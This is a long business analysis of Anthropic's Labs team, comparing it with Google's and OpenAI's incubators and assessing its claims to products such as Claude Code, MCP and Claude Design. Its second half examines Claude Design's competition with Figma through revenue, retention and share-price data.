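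NotebookLM is the best evidence that he was wrong. Google introduced it in May 2023 as a Google Labs experiment called Project Tailwind. Users upload documents and ask questions about them, and the answers point to the relevant passages. In September 2024 Google added a feature that turns the documents into a podcast-style conversation between two artificial voices. The feature became very popular, and Google later included NotebookLM in its paid software for businesses.

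The Google Labs team has often admitted to releasing prototypes before the technology could fully support them, according to Sequoia Capital's *Google I/O Afterparty*. What the team learned from users was often valuable once the models had improved enough to support the products. This is close to Mann's advice to build for the model that will exist in six months. But people tend to hear this story from teams whose products survived, since teams whose early prototypes never recovered are less likely to be invited to talk about them.

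Google Labs produced NotebookLM only months after Google had cut Area 120, so a large company's procedures do not always prevent a separate team from succeeding. Like Anthropic's Labs, Google Labs had a narrower purpose than Area 120 and worked with models that kept improving.

### OpenAI's OAI Labs

OpenAI has had a similarly named team, OAI Labs, since September 2025. Its founder, Joanne Jang, had led a group of about 14 researchers who shaped the personality of OpenAI's models. She moved to OAI Labs as OpenAI merged her old group into a larger one, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025). Her announcement, reproduced by Crypto News Navigator, described a "research-driven group" that would invent and prototype new ways for people to work with AI, beyond chat and perhaps even agents. The group would report for the time being to Mark Chen,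 who leads OpenAI's research.

Outsiders know little about what the team has done since. It hired Riley Walz, a software engineer famous for satirical web projects, including one that lets visitors search Jeffrey Epstein's emails as if they were in his Gmail inbox. Briefly's *Riley Walz, the Jester of Silicon Valley, Is Joining OpenAI* described the team as secretive about its work. The team has no well-known product, and it is unclear whether it still exists in the same form as of December 2026.

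OpenAI also develops new products in other parts of the company. According to Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’*, it reportedly has 200 engineers working on devices such as a smart speaker, and in March 2026 it announced plans to combine its Atlas web browser, ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in a single desktop app. OAI Labs seems closer to a research group with one broad question than to an incubator that tries many product ideas, so the lack of news from it is weak evidence about teams like Anthropic's.

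### How Labs compares with these teams

Labs is much closer to research than Area 120 was. Area 120 collected ideas from employees across Google, and the former member thought the best ones started from something users needed. Labs often starts from what a new model can do, which researchers may tell the team about before the model's release. OAI Labs, which began under the head of research, may be closer still. But a team that knows a model's new abilities early can easily build something just because it has become possible. Krieger's preference for people with conviction about a problem, not only a solution, should help guard against this.

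Labs also has strong support from Anthropic's leaders. Mann is a co-founder of the company, and Krieger reports to its president, according to Field. Krieger's 20 months as product chief may be just as useful. O'Reilly and Tushman describe a similar arrangement at the contact lens maker Ciba Vision, where the leaders of six breakthrough projects reported to one research executive who knew the existing business well and had close ties to executives throughout the company. Ciba Vision's sales more than tripled in ten years.

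But senior support can disappear. For its last 14 months, Area 120 reported to Pichai through Bavor, yet Bavor wrote the memo explaining why Google was closing most of it. He wanted product development to be "opinionated and focused". It is also unclear whether anyone in Anthropic's Product organization benefits from helping a Labs project. Employees who own shares have some interest in the whole company's success, but many of Google's employees owned shares too.

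The handover rule is probably the most important difference. Projects that graduated from Area 120 usually joined an existing division with its own plans, such as Chrome or Google Cloud. A Labs project usually gets its own team, so the people who care most about the product can stay with it. Cherny, for example, still runs Claude Code. This should make orphaned products less common, although it does not protect the smaller ideas that other teams absorb as features. Tables lasted four years after it graduated, and no Labs product has been independent for that long.

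The rest of the company pays for Labs, as it did for Area 120. Anthropic can easily afford it. Its run-rate revenue had passed $65 billion by July 2026, according to Latent Space. If each of Labs' 20 or so members cost $2 million a year, including computing power, the yearly total would be $40 million, or about 0.24% of what Anthropic earned between July and September.

Low costs don't protect a team much, though. Area 120 was a tiny part of Google, which was still highly profitable when it made the cuts. Anthropic also now has public shareholders. Before the listing, 机器之心 warned that Labs would have to keep room for uncertain work while the company pursued clearer business targets.

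Anthropic differs from the companies that March and Blank had in mind. When Google started Area 120, it was 17 years old and hundreds of millions of people relied on its products. Anthropic has sold Claude only since 2023 and still changes its main products constantly, so exploration and exploitation are less distinct there. Labs therefore probably meets less resistance from the rest of the company, but Anthropic also has less need for a separate team while its ordinary product teams are still experimenting.

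Labs has never been through a bad year either. Google made its first deep cuts to Area 120 more than six years after launching it, while the expanded Labs is less than a year old and has existed only during rapid growth. The first Labs team probably ended because its products succeeded and its members moved on to work on them.

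## Which products came from Labs

The best reply to these doubts is that Labs has already produced successful products. How strong that reply is depends on which products Labs can fairly claim. Anthropic and the people who have worked there all credit Labs with Claude Code and MCP, but they disagree about the rest.

### The competing lists

In its January post, Anthropic credited "this approach" with Claude Code, MCP, Skills, Claude in Chrome (a browser extension that lets Claude click and type on web pages) and Cowork. That approach included scaling products up, which is the Product organization's job, so Anthropic didn't quite claim that Labs made all five, though a reader could easily think so. On X, the company more directly called Labs the team behind Claude Code, MCP and Cowork.

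Cherny named Claude Code, MCP and the Claude desktop app as Labs products on a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Traces' *Summary* of the interview, and again on Lenny's Podcast, according to the notes in *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* (2026). A speaker who spoke as a member of Labs gave the longest list, in a talk about Claude Design transcribed in Sozai's *Designing with Claude*. Mann's list, as 机器之心 retells it from Business Insider, is one of the shortest.

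| Product | Anthropic's post (January 2026) | Message on X (January 2026) | Cherny (February 2026) | Labs speaker (2026) | Mann (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MCP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skills | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| Cowork | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Desktop app | – | – | Yes | – | – |
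| Claude Design | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Hands-free audio | – | – | – | Yes | – |

Dates explain some of the gaps. Cherny was describing the first team, whose members had moved on before Cowork came out, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Design until April 2026. The lists were also informal. The Labs speaker named "a few products" that the audience might know, and Cherny left out Skills even though he told Platformer that one member of the first team had worked on it.

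Cowork's omission is harder to explain. Anthropic credited Cowork to Labs the day after releasing it, but neither the Labs speaker nor Mann later listed it among Labs' products, though by then it was one of the company's main products.

### How Claude Code began

Cherny told Platformer that Anthropic was interested in coding before Labs existed, partly for safety research. He told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic planned to make its models good at coding first, because that would also make them good at using tools, and to try new abilities on technical customers before offering them to everyone else.

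For a while the models were not reliable enough. 深流研究所's *拆解Anthropic*, an analysis published in August 2026, reports that after Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023, users complained that it was bad at following instructions. Dianne Penn, the company's first technical product manager, went through failed sessions with her team and found that about 80% of these early complaints arose because Claude could not consistently write correct JSON, a strict text format that programs use to exchange data.

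A missing bracket can make an agent's task fail, though it hardly matters in a chat. The agent sends a request to a program at every step, and the program rejects any request it can't parse. If 5% of requests are faulty and nothing catches the errors, a task with 20 requests succeeds only about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

By late 2024 the models had improved, and researchers told Mann's team that a new one was promising as a coding agent. Mann assigned Cherny, who had just joined from Meta, to build something with it. According to 李, Cherny first proposed a tool for analyzing code, but Mann thought this too timid and told him to aim bigger.

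Cherny tells the story differently. "There was no master plan," he said in spring 2025 in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, a podcast interview. He had been trying out uses for the model through the public interface that Anthropic's customers pay for. To learn how the interface worked, he wrote a simple chat program that ran in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Nobody had asked him to write it, according to Traces.

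Cherny then gave Claude a tool for running commands on his computer, using code he copied from Anthropic's documentation. When he asked what music he was listening to, Claude wrote a small script that got the answer from his Mac. Cherny concluded that the model "just wants to use tools". He also had it take screenshots of his video player and explain what was happening. These were toys, but once he let the program work on code, he began using it every day.

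Both accounts can be true if Mann set the direction and Cherny found the product's form by accident. Cherny had a broad mission to prototype what might come next, and he had the terminal tool within a month, according to *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), a report by the start-up campus Station F on a talk he gave there. Mann's account makes Labs look more deliberate, which suits him because he runs it. Cherny's was on record by spring 2025, before Claude Code was a big business, so it is probably less influenced by hindsight. But "no master plan" also makes a better story, and Cherny may have left out the instructions that came first.

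### How the tool spread inside Anthropic

Colleagues were using the prototype to write code two days after Cherny made it, according to Traces. He gave it to his team and then to all of Anthropic's engineers and researchers. About 20% of the engineers used it on the first day and half of them by the fifth, according to *How Claude Code is built* (2025). Cherny remembers the chart of daily users going almost straight up. Dario Amodei asked him whether he was forcing engineers to use it, Bloomberg reported.

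Most of the first people to work on the tool found it themselves. Sid Bidasaria joined Anthropic in November 2024, came across an early version and asked to help. Cat Wu, who became its product manager, was using it to make charts from data and kept sending Cherny suggestions. Anthropic was already looking for a product manager, and Cherny told his manager that he wanted her. Cherny told Platformer that he worked on the tool every night and weekend and even dreamed about it.

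People at Anthropic then disagreed about whether to sell the tool or keep it for the company's own engineers. Keeping it would have given those engineers an advantage over programmers at other AI companies. Cherny was confident that outsiders would like it because so many of his colleagues did.

Those colleagues used the tool for free, though, while outside users in the first months spent an average of about $6 a day, Wu told Latent Space. Some people at Anthropic ran up more than $1,000 in usage in a single day. The early enthusiasm was good evidence that programmers found the tool useful, but not that anyone would pay for it.

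### The preview and the later models

Anthropic released the preview of Claude Code in February 2025 with the Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, remembers it as a bullet point in that launch, according to AI Engineer (2026), a conference's report of his talk with two members of the Claude Code team. Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May, when it also launched Opus 4. Krieger, who was still running Product, introduced Wu at the company's developer event, where she had Claude Code add a table feature to the drawing program Excalidraw, according to the transcript in *From Cat Wu* (2026). By July the team had about ten engineers.

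Cherny deliberately kept Claude Code bare. He told Latent Space that if he had wanted a product with wide appeal right away, he would have made a code editor like Cursor, which he also used. He built Claude Code for a time when the model could do more on its own, so he spent little time on menus or on software to make up for the model's weaknesses. For example, when a conversation grew too long for the model to handle, the team tried several clever ways of trimming it before settling on asking Claude to summarize it.

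This design meant that each better model improved the product with little extra work. According to AI Engineer, Wu at first read every permission request, often refused it, and asked Claude whether it had looked at particular files. Newer models let her supervise less. She says many of her team's feature requests can succeed on the first attempt with Fable, which Anthropic launched in June 2026.

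It is less clear how big a difference the May 2025 models made. Cuofano writes that Cherny used the tool for perhaps 10% of his own code until Opus 4 arrived, and Cherny's later estimates for that spring were 20 to 30%. But shortly before Opus 4 came out, Cherny told Latent Space that Claude had written 80 to 90% of the code in Claude Code, with a lot of human review.

The figures may measure different things. Cherny preferred to do some of the intricate work himself, so he could have written more by hand than the rest of his team. But he gave the higher figure at the time and the lower ones from memory, months later. If the higher figure is right, Claude Code was already doing most of its team's programming before the model that supposedly made it usable came out.

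### MCP, the desktop app and Skills

The engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers started MCP, and Anthropic published it in November 2024. Before that, a developer who wanted an AI system to read a company's calendar and its customer database had to write a separate connection for each. Connecting five AI systems to 20 data sources this way could take 100 pieces of software, but 25 are enough if every system and source follows the same standard.

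Cherny counted only one person for MCP in the first Labs team, so one of its two creators may have worked elsewhere in the company. Every list still credits MCP to Labs. Anthropic's rivals also use it. In October 2025 OpenAI built its kit for making apps inside ChatGPT on MCP, as TechInformed reported. Two months later Anthropic handed the standard to a new foundation, so MCP is now shared infrastructure rather than an Anthropic product in the usual sense.

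Only Cherny lists the desktop app, but he was on the team and remembers that two of its five members worked on it. The app is the least novel of these products, since at first it mostly showed Claude's website in its own window. It became more important later because a desktop app can open files on the user's computer, as Cowork does.

Skills came out in October 2025. Two months later, Anthropic made the format an open standard, like MCP, and added a directory of skills from other companies, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Skills are now an ordinary part of Claude. A sales plugin for Salesforce, released in September 2026, includes 37 of them. Business customers can also have Claude scan other people's skills for malicious content.

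### Claude in Chrome and Cowork

Anthropic tested Claude in Chrome for months, then offered it in beta to everyone on its expensive Max plan in November 2025 and to all paying customers in December.

The Labs speaker says the extension came out of Labs. Mann told Business Insider only that some Labs prototypes had ended up in it. Labs may have made the first version and later added to it, or another team may have built the extension and included several Labs ideas. Labs contributed either way, but the case for calling the extension a Labs product is weaker than it is for Claude Code.

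Cowork moved faster. Anthropic released it on 12 January 2026 for Max subscribers with Macs and extended it to the cheaper Pro plan four days later. It left the preview stage on 9 April and reached the web and phones in July. In September Anthropic began making all of Cowork's features available in any conversation with Claude, so users no longer have to choose between chat and Cowork.

Reports at launch said Cowork took about a week and a half to build. This agrees with Krieger's figure of ten days, which covers the first public version but not the long exploration before it.

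The team also had most of the parts already. Anthropic's release notes describe Cowork as bringing Claude Code's abilities to the desktop app, with connections through MCP. By then, the Claude Code prototype, MCP and the desktop app were all more than a year old, and the first Labs team had worked on all three. Ten days is impressive for combining them and adding a safe place for Claude to work, but it is a poor guide to how long a new kind of product takes.

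This may also explain why Cowork appears on only some lists. Anthropic could call it a Labs product because it combined what Labs had made. But in practice it belongs with Claude Code, and Quartz (2026) describes Wu as head of product for both.

### The billion-dollar figure

Anthropic wrote in January that Claude Code "grew from a research preview to a billion-dollar product in six months". The billion is annualized revenue. InterCapital, an investment firm, writes that Claude Code passed $1 billion in annualized revenue in November 2025, or about $83 million a month. Even at that rate since the February preview, its total revenue by then would have been less than $1 billion.

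The six-month figure is correct only if Anthropic counted from the general release in May. The sentence names the preview as the starting point, and that came out in February, nine months before November. Nine months would still be remarkably fast, so the error matters little, but it leaves out the three months when a small team improved the product with its first outside users, which is the purpose of a research preview.

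InterCapital gives an annualized figure of $2.5 billion for February 2026, or about $208 million a month. PitchBook (2026), which analyzes companies for investors, still used the same figure in a second-quarter report, adding only that it was growing.

The true figure in December 2026 is probably much higher. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, estimates that the whole company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026. If Claude Code were still at $2.5 billion, it would account for only about 3% of that, which would be strange for a product that PitchBook estimates has 54% of the market for coding tools in large companies.

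Any figure for Claude Code's revenue also depends on how Anthropic divides its subscription income. A subscriber pays one price for chat, Claude Code and Cowork, so Anthropic has to decide how much of the $20 or $200 to count as Claude Code revenue. A different rule could change the figure considerably.

### What the MCP downloads measure

Anthropic's figure of 100 million monthly downloads for MCP is harder to interpret, because MCP is a set of rules that people don't download as such. The figure almost certainly counts downloads of the free software packages that programmers use to add MCP to their own products. When Anthropic gave MCP to the foundation in December 2025, it reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript packages. The 100 million figure from January appears to be the same count, rounded up.

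Downloads of this kind far outnumber users. Many companies test their software automatically after every change, and each test may download all the packages again. A project that does this 50 times a day produces 1,500 downloads a month, so about 67,000 such projects could account for all 100 million. But a company can also download a package once and use it in a service with millions of customers.

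The January count shows that developers use MCP widely, but it doesn't measure how many people benefit from it, and it is almost a year old. OpenAI's decision to adopt a rival's standard is stronger evidence that MCP succeeded.

### Labs products since January 2026

Claude Design, from April 2026, is the only new product that Anthropic has clearly credited to Labs since the expansion. In its release notes for the Claude apps, Anthropic calls it "a new Anthropic Labs product". No other entry between January and early November 2026 mentions Labs, although the notes cover several other new products, including Claude Tag in June and a personal finance service in November.

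The "hands-free audio" that the Labs speaker mentioned may be a second example. It fits Mann's story about pressing researchers to improve an audio model's Amharic, but the speaker didn't name a product or give a date, and the work may be older than the expansion.

Claude Duet is the kind of product one would expect from Labs, but it is uncertain whether it came from there. Anthropic opened a research preview on 21 October 2026, with a waiting list, for Pro and Max subscribers in the United States. Duet is a separate app for professionals and small business owners that works without waiting for instructions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026), it monitors the user's connected apps, sends a short summary each morning and gets in touch during the day only when something needs attention. Users can also give it tasks, from scheduling a meeting to building a web app, and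 it keeps working on them while they are away.

Duet is supposed to check with the user before acting on their behalf. It never sees passwords directly, and a separate system examines its actions to block any the user didn't ask for. Anthropic took this system from Claude Code and based Duet's defenses against malicious instructions on its research into agents that use browsers. It also added a new check on each message to prevent leaks of sensitive information.

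Anthropic introduced Duet as its own product, without the Labs label it had given Claude Design six months earlier. This evidence doesn't support counting Duet as a Labs product. Labs could still have made an early prototype, since projects usually leave the team before they are large enough to launch. If so, the label may depend on when a project leaves Labs, and the public list will understate what the team does.

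Claude Tag more likely came from outside Labs. It lets people in the workplace chat service Slack give Claude a task by mentioning it. Wu presented it and told Reuters, according to Quartz, that much of what it does was already possible but that being able to tag Claude made it "really powerful". In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) reported that Claude Tag now completes 65% of the product engineering changes to the Claude Code team's software. Like Cherny's terminal program, Claude Tag is a new form for an existing ability, but an established product team seems to have developed it.

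### How much credit Labs deserves

Labs gave Cherny time and a broad assignment. A manager on an ordinary product team might reasonably have asked why he was writing a program to identify his music. By Mann's account, Mann also pushed him toward something more ambitious. Cherny could also give an unfinished tool to hundreds of skilled programmers within weeks. Those programmers worked for the company as a whole, but the other advantages came from how Labs was set up.

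But the same arrangements also produced the bets that failed, which Mann estimates are 70 to 80% of the total, so something else must have set Claude Code apart. It may have been Cherny's persistence, or the help of Bidasaria and Wu, whom nobody had assigned to the project at first. In the talk that Sozai transcribed, the Labs speaker said the method has much in common with the "lean startup" approach that many young companies use, and that the biggest difference is how fast Labs goes through each round.

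Much of the revenue is due to better models. Other coding agents ran in a terminal before Claude Code, and Latent Space traces the category to the earlier success of a tool called Aider. OpenAI also had a terminal agent, and Cursor, which had a different design, reached a $9 billion valuation by spring 2025. The most likely reason so many coding products did well at once is that the models had become good enough. Claude Code also grew from $1 billion to $2.5 billion just as Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

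Models can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's competitors could pay to use the same ones. Claude Code's makers knew earlier what was coming, and they had designed a tool that would improve as the models did. But this knowledge did not depend entirely on Labs. Penn was already connecting users' complaints with researchers' work in 2023, a year before Labs started, and has since held titles covering both research and Labs, according to 深流研究所. An ordinary product team with the same contacts might have learned the same things as early.

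Labs can claim to have started Claude Code, but the Product organization and the company's sales staff also deserve some of the credit for its success. A handful of people built the preview version. Its revenue grew to a billion-dollar rate after the general release, when the product had outgrown Labs and had its own engineers and a place in Anthropic's subscriptions.

MCP depended less on the models and more on outsiders agreeing to use it, and Anthropic made adoption easier by keeping the standard open. Cowork depended mostly on the products that came before it. In both cases, the first Labs team made something others could build on. This may be its most valuable contribution, though revenue figures don't measure it.

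Labs therefore has a strong claim to have started Claude Code and MCP, and a reasonable claim to have started Skills. It can claim shared credit for Claude in Chrome and Cowork. Nearly all of this work predates the expansion. The larger team that Krieger joined has released one product so far, Claude Design, which has been available for less than eight months.

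## The objection that Labs competes with Anthropic's customers

Claude Design does some of the same work as software from Figma, a design company that builds Claude into its own products. The release of Claude Design drew attention to an objection that could apply to much of what Labs makes. Anthropic sells its models to other software companies and can see from their spending which uses of Claude people will pay for. Labs can then build its own product for one of those uses and sell it to the same people.

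A customer in this position has trouble competing. Anthropic knows what its next model will be able to do before any customer does, and it also has a cost advantage. Suppose a design task costs Anthropic 40 cents in computing, and it charges outside companies a dollar. A company that resells the task has to charge more than a dollar to make a profit, while Anthropic can profit at 50 cents or include the task in a subscription that people already pay for. The customer's payments to Anthropic also help fund the competing product.

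Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, gave a version of this warning in Business Insider's profile of Labs. As 李 retells it, he thinks Anthropic is in a delicate position because its new tools may compete with software its business customers already use. As Anthropic builds up its platform, it may add features that let people rely less on other companies' products. The complaint extends beyond design software, judging by the title of The Information's *Anthropic Blindsides Its Business Partners*.

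### From partner to competitor

Figma makes a browser-based tool that designers use to design apps and websites together. It had worked closely with Anthropic to add AI assistants to its products, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma’s board*. Krieger served on Figma's board for less than a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic CPO Mike Krieger resigned from Figma’s board* (2026), so he was also Anthropic's product chief for most of that time.

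Anthropic and Figma were still launching features together in February 2026, a month after Krieger began co-leading Labs. That month they launched Code to Canvas, which turns an interface built with Claude Code into an editable Figma design (Miller, 2026, *Figma Faces Competition as Anthropic Launches Claude Design*).

Krieger resigned from Figma's board on 14 April, effective immediately. The Information reported the same day that Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, would come with design tools that could compete with Figma's main product. Anthropic released Claude Design three days later.

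Figma wrote in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with US regulators, that Krieger's resignation "was not due to any disagreement" over its operations, policies or practices. US securities rules require a company to describe the disagreement if a director resigns over one, and Figma was using the rule's own wording to report that there was none. This doesn't rule out a serious conflict of interest, which a director can have without disagreeing with anyone. Figma did not mention Anthropic in the filing.

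The dates suggest a conflict. Even at the speed Krieger describes, Labs would have needed weeks to prepare Claude Design, so he was almost certainly on Figma's board while the team he co-led was working on a competing product. Directors see a company's plans and finances before the public does. Figma is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law requires its directors to be loyal to it and protect its confidential information. Directors usually handle this kind of conflict by staying out of the discussions it affects, and by resigning if there are too many.

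There is no public evidence that Krieger passed anything from Figma to Labs, and no public record of which discussions he stayed out of. He may also have had a legal reason to leave. US antitrust law generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two large competing companies, but it is unclear whether this applied to Krieger, who no longer had an executive title at Anthropic.

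Labs didn't need Figma's secrets to come up with the idea for Claude Design. In Anthropic's *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it*, the designer describes putting the company's brand rules into prompts so that Claude's output would follow them. The designer turned this into a small internal prototype and shared it. Anthropic's product designers immediately started using it for click-through prototypes, which in ordinary design tools require drawing every state of every screen and connecting them by hand. Later, at a Labs offsite where people pitched ideas, everyone used it to make their slides.

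Any company that employs designers could have noticed the same need. But this is Anthropic's own account, and it covers only the beginning. Knowing Figma's plans would have been more useful later, when Labs was deciding which features to build first and when to launch.

### What Claude Design does

A user describes what they need, and Claude builds a first version. The user can then ask for changes in conversation, comment on an element, edit the text directly, or adjust spacing, color and layout with sliders that Claude makes for that design. Anthropic says users can also start from images, Office documents, their own code or elements captured from a website.

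During setup, Claude reads a team's code and design files and builds a design system from them. A design system is the set of colors, typefaces and reusable parts, such as buttons and menus, that keeps a company's products looking alike. Claude applies it to every new project. The prototypes are made of code, so people can click through them like finished products. When a team wants to turn a prototype into a real product, Claude packages the design for Claude Code to build.

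At launch, Claude Design was a research preview for subscribers to the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans, though Enterprise administrators had to switch it on. Anthropic didn't charge extra for it, and usage counted toward subscribers' existing limits. This is a real instance of the cost advantage in the example above.

Users could export their work to PDF, PowerPoint, a web page or Canva, a popular design tool for non-designers. Figma was not on Anthropic's list of export formats.

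*Anthropic Launches Claude Design as Figma Stock Falls 7%* (Janosi, 2026) reports that the first users thought Claude Design made competent interfaces with little effort but nothing truly unique. Some hit their usage limits within days. Janosi thought the intended user was a founder, product manager or marketer who needs something polished quickly. If those were its only users, Claude Design would mostly compete for work that never reached a professional designer, and it would threaten Figma less.

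But Anthropic soon added features for professional design teams. By Anthropic's count, more than a million people used the product in its first week (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic expands Claude Design with new connectors*). In June the company let teams import several design systems and had Claude check each design against the chosen system before showing it. Large teams could also appoint an administrator to approve a standard design system and limit who could change it. Such controls are useful to a company with 50 designers rather than a founder with a pitch deck, and companies like that are Figma's best customers. The same update connected the product more closely to Claude Code (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic's design assistant now works better with its coding agent*).

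In October Anthropic took Claude Design out of beta and offered it on every plan, including the free one. By then it was available in any conversation with Claude, along with similar tools for documents and slides. Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) reports that people had made more than 45 million documents, slide decks and designs since the company added the three tools to conversations. The total doesn't show how many were designs, or how many would otherwise have been made in Figma.

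Anthropic will close the separate Claude Design website on 14 December 2026, according to its *Move from standalone Claude Design to Claude*. The product will have gone from a Labs preview on its own site to a standard part of Claude in less than eight months. This makes it a more serious competitor, because people who would never have looked for a design tool now have one in Claude.

### What the share prices measure

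Figma's shares rose about 5% after it disclosed Krieger's resignation, according to Shopifreaks, and fell 7% on the day Anthropic released Claude Design, according to Janosi. Miller puts the fall at between 6% and 7.7%. Figma was worth roughly $10 billion at the time, so a 7% fall reduced its market value by about $700 million.

The $700 million Figma lost that day was market value, and it may not have lost any sales. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so it can change as soon as their expectations do. Suppose investors believe that a successful product from Anthropic would make Figma worth 35% less, and the launch raises their estimate of the chance of this from 20% to 40%. Even if no customer has left, the shares fall from 93% of their value without the threat to 86%, a drop of about 7.5%.

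The 5% rise is harder to explain. The Information's report came out on the day Krieger resigned, and news that a close partner was preparing a competing product should have lowered the share price. Investors may not have believed the report, or other software shares may have risen too. The two moves together left the shares about 2% lower (1.05 × 0.93 ≈ 0.98). Changes this small are common for a company like Figma, so neither is strong evidence of what investors thought of Claude Design.

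### The fall in software shares in early 2026

Investors were worried about AI companies well before April. At the end of January, Anthropic released plug-ins for Cowork, its desktop agent. The plug-ins packaged instructions and connections to other software for particular kinds of office work, including legal work. Shares in software companies fell sharply in the following days. On 6 February, Fortune ran the headline "Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff."

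The plug-ins can't account for the whole trillion-dollar fall, which is measured from the shares' recent highs. Fortune (2026) reported on February 18 that a little more than $285 billion of it had come that month, so most of the fall happened before investors had more than a day or two to react to the plug-ins.

The plug-ins still made the threat easier to picture. Many software companies charge per user. If an agent lets three people do the work of five, a customer can keep the same software but needs fewer subscriptions. Anthropic could therefore reduce a company's sales without copying its product.

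Figma had already lost much of its value when Claude Design came out. Its shares passed $140 after it went public in 2025 and were down to about $23 by mid-February, Fortune reported. They were at $17.22 in late November, 54% lower than at the start of 2026, according to Jadeja (2026), in *FIG Stock Could Surprise Wall Street as Figma Pushes Deeper Into AI*, which implies a price of about $37 in January. The shares lost about $14 of that year's roughly $20 decline, or 70%, by mid-February, two months before Claude Design came out.

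Shares in other software companies fell too. ServiceNow, which makes software for running companies' internal services, saw its shares drop 27% in late October even though it had raised its forecast for the year, according to EconoTimes' *Figma Expands AI Credits at Current Prices as Shares Fall 7%* (2026). Claude Design was probably a small part of Figma's trouble with investors, though some may have sold in February because they expected a product like it.

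### Figma's results since the launch

Sales figures are a better test than share prices, and Figma's sales have kept growing quickly. Claude Design was available for most of the second quarter of 2026 and all of the third.

| Quarter | Revenue | Change from previous quarter | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $303.8 million | +11% | +40% |
| January–March 2026 | $333.4 million | +10% | +46% |
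| April–June 2026 | $370.1 million | +11% | +48% |
| July–September 2026 | $391.4 million | +6% | +43% |
| October–December 2026 (forecast) | $402–404 million | +3% | +33% |

Figma also gained large customers. At the end of 2025, 13,861 customers paid it more than $10,000 a year and 1,405 paid more than $100,000 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Six months later, each group had grown by about 15%, to 15,964 and 1,635 (Figma, 2026).

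Another measure, net dollar retention, was 136% on both dates. Figma takes the customers that were paying more than $10,000 twelve months earlier and compares what they paid then with what they pay now. At 136%, the group pays 36% more, even after subtracting the revenue lost from customers that left or cut back.

These results rule out a sudden loss of customers, but a gradual loss would take longer to appear in them. Business customers often sign one-year contracts, so one that renewed in March 2026 may not have had a chance to leave yet. The 136% retention figure also excludes customers who pay less than $10,000. Small companies and individuals are the most likely to settle for a tool included in their Claude subscription, and Figma could lose many of them without changing that figure.

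Part of the growth comes from AI credits, which customers buy to use Figma's AI features. The second quarter was the first full quarter in which Figma charged for them. Customers may be paying more for AI while adding fewer ordinary subscriptions than they otherwise would have. Praveer Melwani, Figma's finance chief, said in August that customers were buying more of both.

Growth did slow in the third quarter, and Figma expects it to slow further, but its forecasts tend to be low. It predicted at most $375 million in revenue for the third quarter and brought in $391.4 million, nearly 5% more than the middle of its range. If it beats the fourth-quarter forecast by as much, revenue will reach about $422 million, 8% more than in the third quarter. The slowdown would then look like part of an uneven year rather than the beginning of a decline.

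Investors weren't reassured. Figma published its third-quarter results on 4 November, and its shares fell about 10% during the next day's trading, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Figma Drops 10% After Filing Q3 2026 Results With the SEC* (2026). That was a bigger drop than on the day Claude Design launched. Jadeja attributes the fall to the forecast and to a lower gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product. Figma's adjusted gross margin was 82%, down from 86% a year earlier.

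The lower margin may be the clearest sign of pressure on Figma. In the second quarter its direct costs rose from $27.9 million to $60.5 million, while revenue rose 48%. Unlike most software, AI models cost money to run every time a customer uses them, and Figma has to pay outside companies to run some of them. It can pass this cost on to customers only if they have no cheaper alternative, and they could use Claude Design instead.

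### How the two companies have responded

Figma has added more AI to its product. At its annual conference it announced Code Layers, which let teams turn a static design into a working prototype inside Figma, and it launched an agent that can do repetitive design work. By the end of October, 65% of customers paying more than $10,000 were using the agent every week, according to Jadeja. These features overlap considerably with Claude Design, so both companies are moving toward the same product.

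Dylan Field, Figma's chief executive, argues that AI will make design more valuable. If anyone can produce code cheaply, he said when Figma reported results in August, "value moves up the stack", meaning to the people who decide what to build and how it should look. Field may well be right about designers, but it is less certain that they will keep doing this work in Figma, because a company that shares his view could use Claude Design.

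Figma has also begun to rely less on outside models. The share of AI work handled by its own model doubled in the third quarter, EconoTimes reported, citing CNBC. Melwani said the company is open to using its own model when the results are comparable and it is faster or cheaper. He didn't mention competition from Anthropic, and lower costs would be enough to justify the change. But the change makes Figma less dependent on a supplier that is also a competitor. In the same quarter, Figma gave customers more AI credits without raising prices, which Melwani said might reduce revenue in the short term.

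Labs competes with Figma through one product but has helped it through another, the MCP standard, which came out of the first Labs team. Figma runs an MCP server that lets outside agents, including Claude Code, work with Figma designs. Jadeja reports that about a million people use it every week and that use tripled in the third quarter. If a programmer asks Claude Code to build a screen from a Figma file, Anthropic and Figma both benefit, and the designer has a reason to keep using Figma.

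Anthropic answers the objection mainly through how it designs products. In April it presented Claude Design as a way for designers to explore more ideas and for everyone else to make visual work, and promised to make it easier to connect to tools that teams already used. In October it launched Claude Dashboards, which makes charts from a company's data, and Claude Motion, which makes short animations. Anthropic recommends Dashboards for quick questions and lets users send a dashboard to specialist tools such as Hex or Mixpanel for deeper analysis. Users can also send animations to Adobe, Runway and several other tools.

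This gives partners a place in the process, but only after Claude. Someone who starts in Claude moves to the specialist tool only if Claude's version isn't good enough, and Anthropic hopes to improve that version with every model. The arrangement suits companies whose products do something Claude can't do yet, but it offers little to a company that mainly helps people make a first draft.

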